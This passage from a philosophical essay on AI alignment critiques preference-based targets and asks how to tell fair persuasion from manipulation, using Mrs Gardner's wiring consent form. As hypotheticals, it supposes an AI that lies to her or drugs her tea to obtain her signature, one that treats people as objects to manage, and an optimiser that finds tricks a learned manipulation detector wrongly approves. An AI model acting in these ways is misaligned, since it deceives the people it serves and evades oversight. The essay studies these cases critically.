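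Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe one such being, Emma, an imaginary brain emulation that a company builds by averaging the scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her processing is so disordered that it would be a stretch to credit her with beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years, she is in something like a dream or a psychosis, and she thinks coherently only after about another million. The company's safety methods include confinement, surveillance and changing her goals. Bradley and Saad argue that aligning a being like Emma is apt to wrong her deeply, though they don't claim that doing so ethically is impossible. They extend moral consideration to any system with a non-negligible chance of having interests.

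During the millions of years before Emma becomes coherent, respect for her wants would give her little protection, because she has hardly any wants. If she can suffer, a welfare measure could protect her. Once she is coherent, respect for her wants could protect her in cases where a welfare measure would not. If the company changes her goals until she enjoys working for it, a welfare measure will show only that she is happier. Satisfying her preferences won't protect her either, if the preferences that count are the ones the company gave her.

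### Rules for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment even when the AI is serving ordinary people. We build our preferences out of reasons and values such as health, beauty and honesty, and a ranking of two options leaves out why we ranked them that way. Sometimes we can't rank them at all. For example, a person may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. An AI that gave each option a single score would have to rank one above the other or treat them as equal, even though the person does neither.

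They also suggest an answer to Mindermann and Armstrong. If we assume that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, we can interpret many apparent errors as sensible shortcuts, and give more weight to what people decide after longer thought. Smith's two seconds at the checkout would then count for less than the resolution he made during a week of hives. This added assumption about how people think excludes the reading on which he skilfully pursues what he doesn't want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that part of the appeal of this approach is normative, because it is an attempt to make sense of people as rational creatures.

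Preferences also change. An AI might serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed, but information isn't the only thing that changes preferences. People also adapt to oppressive conditions until they no longer want what they can't have. An AI that serves whatever someone currently prefers may shift those preferences in undesirable ways, and nobody has a clear account of which changes are legitimate.

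Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose aligning an AI with standards for its role, which the people affected should negotiate. A good assistant is unsure what you want, leaves hard choices to you, puts your values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and doesn't manipulate you or harm others on your behalf. They argue that developers already do something similar, since the people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it.

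This replaces preferences as the target, but the AI still has to know about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that to judge whether an action is helpful, one estimates the goals of the person being helped and asks whether the action furthered them. They acknowledge that the assistant will still have to learn what each user prefers. One could write rules in physical terms, such as never touching anyone's body, but a surgeon's assistant would need an exception for patients who have agreed.

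Another way to avoid guessing what people want is to give them more control. A commenter on Christiano's post suggests that when a preference is unclear, the AI should maximise the person's agency, even if they end up with less of what they prefer. For Ella, this would mean stopping her, because death would end all her choices. But counting the physical outcomes a person could bring about doesn't measure their agency. A bucket of sand lets Smith produce far more arrangements of matter than a passport does, but the passport gives him more control over things he might care about. To know that, the AI has to know something about what people care about.

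More recent papers have continued the criticism of preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through their dealings with AI. If we judge a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we can't tell whether it respects their agency or has shaped what they want. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further and argues that even coherent preferences frequently drive societies towards dysfunction and collapse. But aspirations are also wants, so an AI following that advice would have to learn what people want and then decide which of those wants were flaws.

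### Three ways to get a signature

All these proposals need some way to tell when an AI has changed somebody's mind fairly. Suppose an AI manages the Gardners' house, and nobody may replace the kitchen wiring until Mrs Gardner signs a form. The AI could show her a scorched socket and explain how such sockets start fires. If the socket is sound, the AI could lie and say it is scorched. Or it could drug her tea so that she agrees to whatever anyone suggests. In each case something physical reaches her, her brain changes, and her hand signs the form.

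The argument and the lie affect Mrs Gardner through what the words mean to her, and the drug doesn't. Dennett gives a similar example in a footnote, of a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" and will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. What the sign means to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or typeface does. We can't draw this distinction by how a cause enters Mrs Gardner's body. Coffee is a drug, but it may help her read the inspector's report properly, and a flickering light enters through the eyes but can bring on a seizure.

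That distinguishes the drug from the lie, but it doesn't distinguish the lie from the argument. Imagine two Mrs Gardners with identical brains. Their kitchens are also identical, except that the socket behind the cooker is scorched in only one of them. Both women hear "The socket behind the cooker is scorched", and both sign without looking. Their brains go through the same states, so no test that examines only their brains could show that one of them has been deceived.

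| What the AI does | Is the socket scorched? | Does the AI believe it is? | Would a photograph of a sound socket stop her signing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues honestly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes an honest mistake | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lies | No | No | Yes |
| Drugs her | Either | Either | No |

Only the last column is about Mrs Gardner's brain, and its first three entries are the same. To identify the lie, one must also examine the socket and the AI. The socket matters, unlike the doorbell, because she has come to believe something about the socket.

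Her desires matter too. She signs because she wants her family to be safe from fire. If the AI had told the truth about the wiring and lied only about the electrician's middle name, it would have deceived her, but her signature would still be valid because nothing she wanted depended on the name.

Now suppose she hasn't noticed that the form also contains a clause selling the house. One signature covers both, but she has consented only to the rewiring, because she didn't know about the sale. She can consent to the rewiring without wanting it. She may dread having workmen in the house and agree only because her husband asked her to. So consent differs from desire, but it depends on what she thinks she is agreeing to and on her intending to permit it.

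Even if an AI could predict with certainty that a homeowner would sign a form allowing work on her kitchen, it would be acting without her permission if it started before she signed. She could reasonably complain that the decision was hers.

### Managing people and reasoning with them

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson asked whether we would have to give up resentment, gratitude and forgiveness if we came to believe that causes determine everything we do. Having his hand trodden on by accident may hurt a man as much as having it trodden on out of contempt, but he will generally resent only the contempt. Strawson called such responses participant attitudes, because we have them towards people we are involved with. When we take the objective attitude instead, we see a person as someone to manage, treat, cure or train. We can talk to such a person,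 and even negotiate, but according to Strawson we can only pretend to reason with them.

The objective attitude differs from the physical stance. When the AI lies to Mrs Gardner, it is managing her, and lying well requires it to know more about her beliefs and desires than using the drug would. Attributing beliefs and desires to people is therefore not enough to respect them.

Seeing people as having beliefs and desires does seem necessary for the participant attitudes. To resent what someone did, we have to think they meant it or at least didn't care. Dennett writes that belief-desire psychology helps us understand and empathise with others, but he treats its predictive power as central and thinks we could have no personal relations without it. The Martian example suggests that prediction isn't enough. The Martians can predict Mrs Gardner perfectly, but they can't quarrel with her or forgive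 her as long as they see her only as particles.

Strawson thought we sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary people, for example as a refuge from the strains of involvement, but that human beings can't keep it up towards everyone for long. A machine might do so easily. The attitude isn't always disrespectful. When reasoning with a patient with severe dementia no longer works, a nurse may manage him kindly and well. The danger is that an AI that can predict everybody may see all of us as people to be managed. If it argues with Mrs Gardner instead, she has a chance to check the socket and refuse.

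### A test without beliefs

Perhaps a machine could draw this line by examining causes, without asking what anyone believes. An honest AI's success in persuading Mrs Gardner should depend on the state of the wiring. One could therefore rerun the conversation many times, with dangerous wiring and with sound wiring, and compute

P(she signs | dangerous) − P(she signs | sound).

Suppose that with an honest AI she signs 90% of the time when the wiring is dangerous and 5% when it is sound, a difference of 0.85. With an AI that says whatever will get her to sign, she signs 99% of the time either way, and the difference is zero. This test, which refers only to wires, sounds and ink, can even detect an AI that manipulates her using only true statements, for instance by reading her statistics about house fires at two in the morning whatever the state of the socket.

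But an AI that drugs her only when the wiring really is dangerous would also pass. To exclude it, one has to require that her own brain distinguish dangerous wiring from safe wiring. One could test this by holding the AI's behaviour fixed, giving her different evidence about the wiring, and seeing whether her decision changes. The evidence might be a photograph, a smell of burning or a remark from a neighbour, and these have little in common physically except what they would lead her to believe about the wiring.

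Somebody also has to choose the wiring as the thing the test varies. An AI could make her signature depend just as strongly on the phase of the moon, by arguing well at full moon and badly at other times, and it would get an excellent score if the test varied the moon's phase instead. The wiring is the right choice because she wants her family to be safe.

People could try to train a network to make the distinction. They would label thousands of conversations as fair or manipulative, and the network would learn to predict the labels from Mrs Gardner's brain, the AI's internal states and the state of the house. From these inputs, it could in principle tell the two Mrs Gardners apart, and none of its variables would have to be called a belief. But the people labelling the conversations would have asked what each person believed and wanted. And if an AI tried thousands of ways to get her signature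 and used any that the network approved, it would tend to find tricks that the network had wrongly approved. To recognise a new trick as a trick, someone would have to ask what Mrs Gardner thought she was signing and why she signed it.
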